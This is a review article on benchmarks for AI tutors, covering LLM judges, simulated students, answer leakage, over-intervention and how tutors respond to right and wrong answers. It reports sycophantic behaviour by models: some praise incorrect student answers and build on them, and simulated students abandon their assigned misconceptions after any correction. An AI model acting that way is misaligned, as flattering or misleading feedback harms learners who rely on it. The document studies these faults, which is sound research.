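It is hard to tell from before-and-after tests how a tutor got its results. *SIT-Eval* (Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues, 2026) checks the tutor's conduct at every turn. It uses 12 rules drawn up with teaching specialists and a list of nine things a student might do, such as making a mistake, going off topic, panicking or replying ambiguously. Before each turn, a program picks one of the nine at random, and a language model writes a student message to match. After the tutor replies, an LLM judge checks the reply against the rules that apply. For instance, if the student has just completed a step correctly, the tutor should praise them, ask a leading question and not reveal the next step.

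In one conversation, two people share $100 in the ratio 3:2, and the student has to find how much the first has left after spending $10. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a prompt containing all 12 rules, passed 25 of 29 checks (86.2%). When the student wrote "I don't understand", Claude failed two checks because it asked two questions at once and didn't ask what was unclear. It failed the other two when the student gave the correct answer, $50, and Claude wouldn't accept it without seeing the working. That broke a rule against interrogating a correct answer and a rule requiring a closing summary.

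That last penalty is debatable. Rejecting a correct answer is bad, but a tutor might also lose points for asking the student to justify it, which can usefully encourage rigour. Mussabayev and colleagues acknowledge that their rules reflect one tradition of tutoring.

Because the program picks each student action equally often, SIT-Eval covers situations that would rarely come up in a sample of ordinary conversations. The drawback is that the student's progress doesn't depend on the teaching. The model playing the student has to carry out the chosen action even if the tutor has just asked it a direct question, so it may act confused right after an excellent explanation.

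The results for individual rules matter more than the totals. With a short prompt, GPT-5 passed 75% of all checks and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 65%. On the rule against revealing new information, GPT-5 passed only 49% but Gemini 79%. A school that cared most about a tutor not giving away answers would choose the wrong model if it went by the total. A low total can also come from faults that have nothing to do with teaching. GPT-5 did worse with the longer prompt mainly because 265 of its 650 replies were empty.

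### How reliable LLM judges are

TutorBench and SIT-Eval both use a language model to mark the replies. In an early test of such judges, Maurya and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and Prometheus 2, a model trained as an evaluator, label the MRBench replies. On most dimensions, the models' labels correlated negatively with those of the human raters. However, both models were small, and the study tried only one prompt.

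Macina and colleagues gave judges a simpler task, choosing between an expert tutor's reply and a novice's. Prompted models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, chose correctly less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Existing reward models for general chat did only slightly better than chance. Macina and colleagues suspect that a better chat reply is fundamentally different from a better teaching reply, which would help explain why models trained on chat preferences give away so many answers.

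Judges given narrower questions have done better. In TutorBench, Claude Sonnet 4's rate of agreement with human experts was 0.78, compared with 0.75 among the experts themselves. Siegel also compared the judge with the experts' majority verdict on the most important criteria, using the F1 score, which reaches 1 only if a judge misses nothing and raises no false alarms. Claude scored 0.82 and the best expert 0.91. So the judge was about as good as a typical expert, but not as good as the best one.

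Mussabayev and colleagues tested their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 artificial dialogues in which about half of the tutor's replies were written to break a rule. It was right in 84.4% of 3,145 checks. It always judged correctly whether the tutor had responded to the student's feelings, but it was right only 77% of the time about whether the tutor had revealed new information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the dialogues and was told which rules to break. Violations written this way may be easier to spot than those a real tutor makes by accident.

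These later judges were stronger models and also answered more specific questions, so it isn't clear how much each change helped. A judge can more easily decide whether a reply mentions that the student added 5 than whether it "provides guidance". Leakage is difficult to judge with either kind of question, because the judge has to work out which information the student already had.

### Students who only pretend to be confused

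The simulated students in EducationQ and TeachBench get questions wrong because they can't answer them, so the first test measures their actual ability. But their errors are those of a language model facing a hard exam, which may be nothing like those of a 12-year-old who forgets to divide every term. The student in SIT-Eval is usually a model pretending that it can't solve the problem. It can make the 12-year-old's mistake on request, but it could easily solve the problem without being taught.

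Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call this the competence paradox. They argue that a model can't forget what it has learned, so its expert knowledge keeps influencing how it plays a beginner. They set three requirements for a good simulated student. It should make its assigned mistake wherever the mistake applies. Its errors and explanations should follow from what it is supposed to know, and stay stable during the conversation. On everything else, it should perform at its assumed level, without using expert shortcuts or answering at random.

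Yuan and colleagues also want researchers to declare what their simulated students know, on a scale from E0 to E4. At E0, researchers haven't specified it. At E1, the student has a fixed set of skills or errors, and at E2 these change as it moves through a curriculum. An E3 student has stable misconceptions that cause its mistakes. At E4, researchers have fitted both its knowledge and its learning to data from real people. A student prompted only to "act like a confused student" is at E0. SIT-Eval's student seems to be at E0 too, since its prompt specifies what it does at each turn but not what it understands.

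Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, found a neat way to test whether a misconception is really there. Take a student who works out 182 − 125 as 63, by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column. An explanation of borrowing should help. Advice about some other misconception shouldn't, and neither should "That's not correct, try again." Do and colleagues gave simulated students all three kinds of feedback and counted how often they switched to the correct answer. They then calculated a selective flip score:

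score = T − (M + G)/2

T is the student's rate of switching after feedback on the right misconception, M is the rate after feedback on a different one, and G is the rate after being told only that the answer is wrong. A student who learned only from relevant help would score close to 1, and one who switched equally often whatever the tutor wrote would score 0.

On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B switched 91% of the time after relevant feedback, 89% after irrelevant feedback and 73% after hearing only that it was wrong. Its score is 0.91 − (0.89 + 0.73)/2, or 0.10. Qwen3-4B scored 0.01. Do and colleagues tested seven models, and all scored near zero, even when the prompt encouraged the student to consider whether the feedback was relevant. They conclude that the models respond to any correction by ceasing to play the student and solving the problem. However, the prompt included the wrong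 answer but not the misconception behind it, so the models had to infer what they were supposed to believe. Training on examples of the desired behaviour raised the score by up to 0.56.

This is a serious problem for any before-and-after test that uses a simulated student. If telling the student to "try again" produces the right answer 73% of the time, a useless tutor will seem to teach well, and a good one will have little room to do better.

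Simulated students also make different errors from real ones. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had models predict each student message in real online chats between maths tutors and middle-school students. When the real student had made an error, GPT-4.1 made the same one only 2 to 3% of the time, whether its prompt contained simple instructions, a personality profile or an example dialogue. GPT-5 mini managed about 1%. Even when given a summary of the student's behaviour in the same conversation, GPT-4.1 reached only 19%. Some of this is unavoidable, since nobody could predict every slip, but the prompted models were also right too often and far too polite. When a tutor invited one student to enter their answer, for example, the student wrote "yes", and GPT-5 mini wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D."

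Scarlatos and colleagues trained small models on real chats. These models were better at matching the students' style and actions, such as acknowledging the tutor or going off topic, but they reproduced the students' errors only 5 to 8% of the time.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, trained a separate simulator for each of 60 people: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 maths students. For each subject, they first trained a small model on data from many learners, then trained a copy of it on each person's records. They measured each simulator's fidelity (how closely it matched that person's own responses) and responsiveness (how often it moved to the correct response after guidance).

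In chess, the simulators predicted the player's actual move 51% of the time, against 23% for GPT-5.4 with the player's history in its prompt. In maths, they predicted which of four options a student had chosen 64% of the time, against 61% for GPT-5.4. Their responsiveness in maths was 92%, against 71% for GPT-5.4.

The responsiveness figures are harder to interpret than the fidelity figures. Yang and colleagues count a success whenever the simulator reaches the correct answer after guidance, without checking whether the real student did so or whether irrelevant guidance would have worked as well. Real maths students don't correct 92% of their mistakes after one explanation. A simulator that corrected itself after every message would get a perfect responsiveness score from Yang and colleagues but a zero from Do and colleagues.

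Adak and colleagues point to a further danger in using the same simulated student to train and test a tutor. If that student gives up its mistakes too easily, the tutor can learn to rely on this, and its test score will then overstate how well it teaches.

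## How much models give away, and why

How much a chat model gives away depends a lot on its instructions. Many students use a model that nobody has told to teach. Lee, Park and colleagues studied such use with StudyChat, a collection of real conversations from an introductory AI course at a US university in 2024 and 2025. Students could ask GPT-4o-mini for help with seven programming assignments, and its entire system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant."

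The researchers sorted the 14,637 replies into five levels, according to how much of the task each reply did for the student.

| Level | What the reply does | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Gives no real help with the task | 2.2% |
| Prompting | Asks the student to think or try something, without pointing towards a solution | 2.0% |
| Hinting | Names a useful concept or function, or says where an error is | 0.3% |
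| Explaining | Explains an approach that the student still has to apply | 40.3% |
| Solving | Gives a complete solution that the student can use as it is | 55.2% |

Only 43 replies were hints. The true share of complete solutions is probably above 55%, because GPT-4o-mini also classified the replies and often mistook a solution for an explanation. In a sample of 300 replies that two of the researchers labelled by hand, it made this mistake 57 times and the opposite mistake nine times. The count also leaves out the last reply of every conversation, because the researchers wanted to know what students did after each reply. If students tended to leave once they had working code, the missing replies would include many solutions.

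These figures describe the model's default behavior and don't show that it was a bad tutor. A student who asks what a function does needs an explanation, and one who asks for code will usually get code. But a student who would have learned more from a hint almost never got one. After a complete solution, students most often asked the model to write something else (29.7%), while after an explanation they most often asked about a concept (40.5%). The type of reply might explain this difference, but differences in the students and their requests could explain it equally well.

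Lee, Park and colleagues also checked whether the average level of help predicted exam results. It added almost no predictive power once they accounted for earlier grades and the kinds of messages each student sent. But this wasn't a good test, because students differed too little in the help they got. Over 95% of replies were at the top two levels.

### Models that could have stayed silent

Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, told models to teach and gave them the option of doing nothing. Their benchmark, INT-BENCH, works like this:

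1. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, plays the student. It solves a problem alone and writes out its reasoning.
2. The teacher model, which has the correct solution, reads this reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece it either waits for more or sends the student a message.
3. The teacher can send only one message. The student then continues from that point and gives a final answer.

The 1,500 problems were split equally among mathematics, debugging code and brain teasers. Without help, the student solved 70% of the maths problems, 45% of the debugging problems and 14% of the brain teasers. Four models acted as teachers, and each went through every problem three times.

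The teachers stepped in on 90% of problems, on average after seeing 18% of the student's reasoning. This is easy to defend for the brain teasers, because the student would have failed most of them.

| Teacher (maths problems) | Stepped in | Stepped in when the student would have been right | Share of the reasoning seen by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (120B) | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 95% | 15% |
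| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81% | 74% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37% | 13% | 46% |

GPT-5.2 interrupted 95% of the student attempts that would have succeeded without its help. The larger gpt-oss model usually wrote its message after seeing one or two pieces of the attempt, when the student had barely restated the problem. Gemini 3 Flash left most successful attempts alone, so models of about the same age differ widely in how readily they interrupt.

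In a second condition, the teacher saw the student's full reasoning, the final answer and whether it was right before choosing whether and where it would have stepped in. The rate fell from 90% to 54%, and to under 3% when the student's answer was right. Teo and colleagues conclude that whether these models step in depends largely on whether the answer is right. So the early interruptions seem to come from uncertainty. A model that can't yet tell whether the student will succeed usually helps, when it could wait and find out.

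The help did some good on the problem at hand, with 25.5% of messages turning a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4% doing the reverse. On the debugging problems, the student's net gain was 24 percentage points when it had to answer immediately after the message and 17 when it went on reasoning, probably because the message already contained most of the solution. In maths, further reasoning still helped.

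To test for learning, the researchers took 100 problems of each type and, for each, wrote a new problem that needed the same skill. The student attempted the new problem with the earlier session in its prompt. Compared with no session, its accuracy changed by −2 points in maths, −4 in debugging and +4 on brain teasers, and none of these changes was reliable. Showing the student its own unaided attempt instead produced changes of −1, −3 and +3, so the teacher's message made a difference of about one point at most. This is weak evidence about people, because the student was a fixed model that could use only what was in its prompt. A person who had read the same message might have remembered something useful from it, or nothing.

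### How people handled the same task

The researchers also recruited 50 people online to act as teachers on 30 of the brain teasers, which need little special knowledge. Half read the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time, as the models did, and the other half read all of it first. Each person worked through six puzzles and could see the solution to each. The table compares the 25 people who read piece by piece with the four models on the same puzzles.

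| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 74% | 94% |
| Average point at which they stepped in | 74% of the way through | 24% of the way through |
| Messages that revealed the full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Messages that left the puzzle nearly solved | 29.7% | 45.1% |
| Messages that revealed the key idea | 27.0% | 31.0% |

About 96% of the models' messages gave away at least the key idea, compared with about two thirds of the people's. These figures combine the last three rows with the messages that gave only the answer.

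One puzzle that shows the difference lists words that gradually turn BEETROOT into YOURSELF and asks what advice they contain. The answer is "Be true to yourself", which is what "BEETROOT to YOURSELF" sounds like. GPT-5.2 stepped in mid-word, when the student had written only that the list starts with "BEETRO". It told the student to read the first and last words aloud and added that BEETROOT sounds like "be true to". One of the people waited until the student had finished reasoning, then suggested saying the phrase aloud without revealing what it sounds like.

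When people knew that the student's answer was right, they still stepped in 40% of the time, while the models never did on these puzzles. Some of these messages praised or confirmed the answer, and others pointed out a wrong step on the way to it. A tutor who cares how the student reached the answer has reason to write even when the answer is right.

The difference in timing is large and convincing. The difference in full solutions is less convincing, because the people gave full solutions in only six of their 111 messages (5.4%). About half of these people had never taught, so they aren't a standard of good teaching.

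The set-up may also have pushed the models towards helping. After every piece, they had to answer yes or no to whether they would step in, whereas people pressed one key to read on and had to stop and type if they wanted to help. A typical debugging attempt ran to about 1,300 characters, which gives a teacher about 25 chances to interrupt. A teacher with a 10% chance of stepping in each time would do so at least once in 93% of attempts (1 − 0.9^25). The limit of one message also makes a vague hint risky, because the teacher can't follow it up. The models' prompt included an instruction to teach "effectively and efficiently" but none to withhold the solution.

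However, GPT-5.2's behaviour is hard to explain by the number of chances it had to step in. When Teo and colleagues showed it a debugging attempt 300 characters at a time, it stepped in after about 300 characters, which was as soon as it could. It did the same when the student was another copy of GPT-5.2. Its intervention rate stayed at 100% when the prompt added "Only intervene if truly necessary" or asked it to help the student reason independently. These checks measured only how often and when it stepped in, so the revised prompts may still have made its messages less revealing.

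### When the prompt forbids giving the answer

Many models do much better when the prompt tells them what to hold back. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina and colleagues ran existing models as tutors on 494 maths problems, then compared them with models they had trained. Llama 3.1 8B was the student, and each conversation could last up to 22 turns.

The system prompt was much stricter than INT-BENCH's. It barred the tutor from stating the final answer before the student reached it, and from naming the method or key formula before the student made an attempt. The student was to choose the method and the next step. If the student really couldn't start, the tutor could demonstrate the idea on a different example.

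The researchers also defined leakage strictly. A conversation fails if the tutor states the answer first, names the method too early or lays out a path that leaves only arithmetic. A giveaway phrased as a question still counts, so a tutor who opened with the 3x = 15 "hint" would fail.

| Model, without tutor training | Conversations with a leak | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 97.8% | 96.4–99.0% |
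| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.9% | 90.7–95.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.7% | 19.0–26.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.9% | 6.5–11.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.9% | 4.9–9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.5% | 3.6–7.7% |

All six models had the same instructions, so the range from 98% to about 5% comes from differences between the models. These are rates per conversation, but the rates per message also differ widely. Qwen3-14B wrote about six messages in a conversation. If each message was equally likely to give away the answer, independently of the others, about 45% of them did. The same calculation for Qwen3.8-27B, which wrote about seven messages, gives 1.3%.

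Size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3.5-9B is smaller than Qwen3-14B and leaked far less. About a fifth of Qwen3.5-9B's messages were empty because it had used up its allowance on private reasoning, and an empty message can't give away an answer. But if a fifth of Qwen3-14B's messages had been empty too, its leak rate would have fallen only slightly. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 had a leak rate of 17%, but that figure means little because 70% of its messages were empty.

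Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the judge, so its own low rate calls for some caution. The student's prompt encouraged it to collaborate with the tutor, so the rates don't show what these models do when a student keeps demanding the answer.

A tutor can avoid leaks and still help too much. Macina and colleagues also tested models on TutorMoments, which continues real tutoring sessions with a simulated student and scores the tutor from 0 to 1 on how well it avoids helping too much. With a plain prompt, Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.52 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.67. When the prompt explained what the benchmark rewards, their scores rose to 0.81 and 0.97. Claude could evidently hold back in most of these situations, but it did so reliably only when the prompt described the desired behavior.

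In one of these sessions, the student had to say which of two number sequences was arithmetic, meaning it grows by the same amount each time. Qwen3.8-27B confirmed the student's choice, explained why one sequence qualified and the other didn't, and told the student which option to select. The student replied "Okay." The tutor didn't give away the answer, because the student already had it, but it supplied reasoning that it could have asked the student for.

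### Text that pairs questions with answers

Researchers have proposed several causes for chat models giving away answers. They have tested the effect of preference ratings by training models, though not as tutors. They have also argued that pretraining text contributes, but have not tested this.

Pretraining may teach models to give away answers, because the text contains an enormous number of questions followed directly by answers, as in forum threads, answer keys and textbooks with worked solutions. Good tutoring mostly happens aloud, and few people write it down. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024), the report on Google's first LearnLM tutor, found only four openly available datasets of human tutoring, all with weaknesses such as low-quality teaching, small size or noisy transcripts.

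Jurenka's team also tried to turn Gemini 1.0 into a tutor with prompts. This worked for simple requests, such as asking for the student's school year and using suitable vocabulary, but most other teaching behaviour was inconsistent. The team attributed this to limits on how far a prompt can move a model away from what it learned in pretraining and instruction tuning. The result fits the argument but doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because nobody on the project changed the pretraining text to see whether the model gave away less.

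The Qwen results suggest that pretraining text can't be the whole explanation. Newer Qwen models leak far less than Qwen3-14B, and the available tutoring text probably didn't improve enough between releases to account for this. Better training in following instructions seems a more plausible reason, although the leakage figures can't confirm it.

Macina and colleagues also suggest that untrained models imitate average human tutors. In TutorMoments, about 29% of the human tutors' moves were telling students answers or solving the problem with them, so a model that imitated them would often help too much. But the evidence for imitation is thin. TutorMoments compared how often models and people made each of 13 kinds of tutoring move, using a distance that is 0 for identical mixtures and at most 1. With a plain prompt, the leading models were 0.32 to 0.39 away from the human tutors. Models without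 the benchmark's criteria in their prompt were 0.28 to 0.43 away from the typical mixture of models given the criteria, so they were not clearly closer to ordinary human tutoring than to the kind the benchmark rewards.

### Ratings of single replies

The way developers collect human preferences may also discourage teaching. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raters normally choose between replies only at the last turn of a conversation. Developers sometimes collect a preference at every turn and continue the conversation with the chosen reply, but the rater still chooses before seeing what that reply leads to.

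Suppose a student is stuck on 3x + 5 = 20, and raters have to choose between two replies. One solves the equation in two clear lines, and the other asks what the student could do to both sides. Eight out of ten raters choose the solution, because they can see that it is correct but can't yet tell whether the question would help the student.

Suppose the conversation continues after the tutor's question. The student divides by 3 and gets x + 5 = 20/3. The tutor asks what happened to the 5. The student realises that they have to divide every term, decides it's easier to subtract the 5 first, and gets x = 5. The original question helped the student reach the answer, but only three turns later, and the raters never saw that turn.

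Say that 60% of students who were asked the question can then solve 4x + 7 = 31 alone, compared with 30% of those who read the solution. Raters could now compare one student from each group and prefer the reply whose student solved the new equation:

- The question wins if its student succeeds and the other fails, which happens in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of comparisons.
- The solution wins in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of comparisons.
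- The other 46% are ties.

The question wins 78% of the comparisons that have a winner (0.42/0.54). A reward model like the one in MathTutorBench would learn to score the solution about 1.4 points higher than the question if trained on the immediate ratings, but the question about 1.3 points higher if trained on the later results. A chat model trained on the immediate ratings would become more likely to give the solution when a student is stuck.

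These numbers are invented, and the outcome depends on who rates the replies. An experienced teacher might prefer the question straight away because they can predict where it leads. But the general problem doesn't depend on the numbers. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) argues that the quality of a reply can depend so much on what comes later that ratings collected before the conversation ends can badly bias training.

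Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) tested part of this explanation in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They took real conversations between an expert and another person, and had a model write each of the expert's messages given the conversation up to that point. They then looked for clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see", which check or show understanding. In English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as the human teachers (in 11.6% of messages, compared with 12.0%), but mostly at different points. It asked clarifying questions in only 0.6% of messages, compared with 3.8% for the teachers.

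To find the cause, they trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, and tested ten versions saved during each stage of training. Instruction tuning had no measurable effect on how closely the timing of the model's questions and acknowledgements matched the experts'. Preference training made the match worse. The correlation between the amount of preference training and agreement with the experts was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.89 for acknowledgements. After preference training, the model asked follow-up questions in 16% of messages, down from 20%. It asked hardly any clarifying questions before or after.

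A likely reason is that 13.8% of the preferred replies in the preference data contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. These preferences were synthetic, but Shaikh and colleagues found similar declines in Llama models that other researchers had trained on human ratings.

This is the most direct evidence that preference training discourages questions, but it may not apply to tutoring with current models. The training experiments used small, old models and conversations about emotional support. A model can also ask many questions and still give away all the answers.

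Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tested whether looking ahead to later turns changes what a model learns. They used ambiguous requests, such as a question about "football", which could mean either of two sports. A simulated user answered each clarifying question, the model gave its final answer, and the clarifying question earned credit if that answer was the one the user wanted. For comparison, they trained the same models with an existing reward model built from 3.8 million ratings of single replies.

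Training that looked ahead worked better for all three small models. They scored 33 to 37 out of 100 for matching the answers users wanted, compared with 28 to 31 for those trained on single-reply ratings. Both versions always asked a question, so the gain came from asking better ones. In a separate experiment, the models could choose between asking and answering. With training that looked ahead, Llama 2 asked a question in response to 56% of requests, up from 12%, and Llama 3 did so for 57%, up from 40%.

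The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the method that looked ahead could check the final answers against the ones users wanted, and the reward model couldn't. The task is also easier than tutoring, because a clarifying question helps in the very next reply and the user only needs to receive an answer. A tutor's question may take several turns to help, and its value depends on what the student can then do without the tutor. Zhang and colleagues' results therefore support the mechanism but don't show how much it contributes to answer leakage.

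### Practice at solving problems

Recent models are trained on problems with checkable answers, and this training doesn't reward them for leaving a step to someone else. If it makes models worse teachers, models tuned for mathematics should teach worse than general-purpose models from the same family. *From Solver to Tutor* makes this comparison with KMP-Bench, its benchmark for mathematics from kindergarten to grade 8.

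Besides comparing tutoring replies, Shi and colleagues tested skills with checkable answers. In one task, the model solves three connected problems of increasing difficulty, and in another, it corrects a student's solution. The table gives the score on the third problem, the score for corrections and the average share of teaching comparisons the model won.

| Model | Solves the third problem | Corrects the student's solution | Wins on teaching |
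|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.2 | 89.5 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 83.2 | 81.0 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0 | 73.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 76.1 | 52.3 | 23.6 |
| KMP-LM-7B | 77.5 | 63.4 | 37.0 |
| GPT-4o | 84.1 | 90.9 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.2 | 96.7 | 41.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 55.9 | 41.1 |

The larger Qwen model tuned for mathematics did much worse at teaching than its general-purpose counterpart, but scored only one point higher on problem solving. The smaller maths model scored 5 points higher than its own counterpart on problem solving and 31 points lower on teaching. MathTutorBench found a similar gap between a maths model and a tutoring model made from it.

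Shi and colleagues call this a trade-off between solving and teaching, but the other results in the table don't look like one. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B did equally well on teaching, although Gemini solved almost twice as many problems. The maths-tuned models were also worse at correcting students' solutions, which is a mathematical task with a checkable result. Tuning for mathematics seems to have made them worse at most things other than solving a problem from scratch. The comparison can't show that rewards for correct answers were responsible, because it uses finished models, whose developers may have changed several parts of the training at once.

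KMP-Bench doesn't measure leakage directly, either. The prompt for each reply specifies which teaching principle the model should follow, such as questioning, explanation or feedback. A model can lose by giving the solution when it should have asked a question, but also by explaining something badly when the student needed an explanation. Among the faults in leading models' replies, the most common was scaffolding that didn't work, at 32.5%, followed by offering something other than what the student needed, at 25.8%.

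Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the replies and had also generated much of the teaching material. Its judgments matched those of human experts on about 90% of the criteria in a sample of 300 replies, so this overlap probably didn't distort the scores much.

The researchers trained their own model, KMP-LM-7B, from the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using 150,000 artificial tutoring dialogues along with general conversations. It beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B on both solving and teaching, so a model can become a better teacher without solving fewer problems. But it scored 18 points lower on teaching than Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose chat model of the same size.

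## Choosing the right help at each step

A tutor can keep the answer back in every message and still give the wrong kind of help. To guide a student through a problem, it has to repeat a short cycle:

1. Infer from the student's messages what they understand.
2. Choose a move, such as a question, a hint, an explanation or saying nothing.
3. Leave the next piece of work to the student.
4. Check what the student did with it.
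5. Adjust, giving less help if they managed it and more help, or a different kind, if they didn't.

Take the student who turned 3x + 5 = 20 into x + 5 = 20/3. The tutor infers that they forgot to divide the 5, so it asks what dividing by 3 does to each term on the left. If the student now writes x + 5/3 = 20/3, the tutor can let them continue on their own. If they write the same thing as before, repeating the question probably won't help. The tutor could switch to plain numbers and ask them to work out (6 + 9) ÷ 3 in two ways. Dividing only the 6 gives 11, but 15 ÷ 3 is 5.

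The tutor has to repeat this cycle at every step of a problem. According to *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026), VanLehn's review of tutoring research found that computer tutors which give feedback on each step are nearly as effective as human tutors.

A mistake early in the cycle undermines the steps that follow. If the tutor accepts the incorrect equation x + 5 = 20/3, it will ask for the next step, and even a well-phrased question will build on the error. Some models barely start the cycle. In INT-BENCH, for example, some stepped in before the student had shown what they could do.

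### How models respond to right and wrong answers

In *Discerning Minds or Generic Tutors?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested several parts of this cycle with a benchmark called GuideEval. They began with 800 real conversations in which an AI tutor used questions to guide students through middle-school problems. Annotators corrected the tutor's factual errors and labelled each student message as a right answer, a wrong answer, a sign of understanding or a sign of confusion. The researchers then rewrote some messages to mean the opposite, so they could test a model on both a right and a wrong answer at the same point in a conversation. This produced 5,177 test cases, split almost evenly among the four types.

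Fifteen models each wrote the tutor's next message. Their prompt told them to ask one guiding question at a time and not to give the solution. GPT-4o-mini then scored the replies on three phases of guidance:

- Perception is whether the tutor recognises that an answer is right or wrong. A reply gets 1 for saying so, 0.5 for implying it and 0 for misjudging the answer.
- Orchestration is whether the tutor adapts its teaching. It should move on when the student has understood, and otherwise help with the specific difficulty. A reply gets 1 or 0.
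- Elicitation is how much thought the tutor's question demands, from 0 for no question to 3 for one that requires reasoning or applying an idea in a new situation.

The table shows average scores on perception and orchestration for seven of the models.

| Model | Recognises a right answer | Recognises a wrong answer | Helps after a wrong answer | Helps after confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
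| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| SocraticLM | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.49 |

All 15 models scored higher for recognising right answers than wrong ones. The scoring exaggerates this gap, because a tutor that responds to a wrong answer by asking "What happened to the 5?" gets only 0.5, though many teachers would prefer that question to "That's wrong." But the scoring can't explain the whole gap. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.43 on wrong answers. Even if it never stated outright that an answer was wrong, it must have scored 0 on at least 14% of them, which means it treated those answers as right.

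The score for helping after a wrong answer is fairer, since a tutor can earn it without using the word "wrong". Even so, Claude Sonnet 4 gave no useful guidance about the error in 36% of cases, and GPT-4.1 in 39%. Every model did better when the student wrote that they were confused than when the only sign of confusion was a wrong answer. The judge used different criteria for the two situations, which may explain part of the difference. A plain statement of confusion is probably also easier to act on than a mistake the tutor has to interpret.

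SocraticLM did worst, although it was trained specifically to teach by asking questions. This version was built from GLM-4-9B, a general-purpose model that scored 0.41 for recognising wrong answers and 0.35 for helping after them. The training seems to have made the model less responsive to students' replies.

The models also asked questions of about the same difficulty whether the student's answer was right or wrong. On the scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4.1's questions averaged 2.25 after a right answer and 2.13 after a wrong one. Llama 3.3's were slightly harder after a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's dropped the most, by 0.3 points. A four-level scale can miss a useful change, such as a calculation with smaller numbers, but these differences are tiny.

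Liu and colleagues also read low-scoring replies and found the same faults in several models. One was praising students whether or not they were right. When a student gave 30 as a divisor instead of 36, GPT-4.1 congratulated them and used 30 in its next step. Another student solved a pair of equations but swapped the two values. GLM-4-plus replied "Very good!", then wrote the correct values without mentioning the difference.

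Models also went back over things the student already knew. When one student correctly calculated that reading 128 pages in four days means 32 pages a day, DeepSeek-V3 told them to think again and asked how many pages the book had. Qwen3-8B confirmed that a student's answer of 270 was right, then asked them to double-check it anyway.

Sometimes a model wrote nearly the same reply to students in opposite states. To measure this, the researchers counted how often a model responded well to both versions of the same moment. GPT-4.1 did so for about 55% of the pairs that contrasted understanding with confusion and 54% of the pairs that contrasted a right answer with a wrong one. Qwen3-32B did so for 84% and 76% of these pairs, respectively.

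GuideEval tests only one reply at a time, and the newest models it covers date from mid-2025. A small model judged the replies, though it agreed with human annotators on 89% to 97% of a sample, depending on the criterion.

### Steps the tutor doesn't expect

Many correct steps differ from the one the tutor had in mind. For 3x + 5 = 20, subtracting 5 is the most convenient first step. Dividing every term by 3 is also valid, but it brings in fractions, and dividing only some of the terms is wrong. A tutor should respond differently to each of these steps.

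*Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* (Yasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on this distinction in propositional logic, where students apply fixed rules to derive a conclusion from given statements. For example, a student can derive "the match is off" from "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining". Students can often reach the conclusion by several routes, and a computer can check each step exactly. The study covered 10,836 pairs of student solutions and model feedback, under three feedback conditions.

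The models almost always judged the best steps correctly, but they too often rejected valid steps that weren't the best and approved steps that were wrong. A tendency to agree with students would explain approving wrong steps, but not rejecting valid ones. The models may be judging steps partly by how closely they resemble a familiar solution, though the error pattern alone isn't enough to establish that.

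Rejecting a correct step and approving a wrong one both damage learning. Suppose a student is solving 3x + 5 = 20. If she divides every term by 3 and the tutor says this is wrong, she may conclude that she isn't allowed to divide first. If she forgets to divide the 5 and the tutor approves x + 5 = 20/3, she will probably make the same mistake next time.

Rule-based tutors, which predate chat models, rarely have this problem because experts have written down which steps are valid. *TutorGym* (Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan, 2025) connected language models to existing tutors of this kind and had them do the same job. In ten areas of maths, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly labelled 81% of right steps but only 25% of wrong ones. GPT-4o correctly labelled 43% of wrong steps but only 28% of right ones. Random guessing would score about 50% on each. When asked to show the next step, the four models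 tested were right between 36% and 57% of the time.

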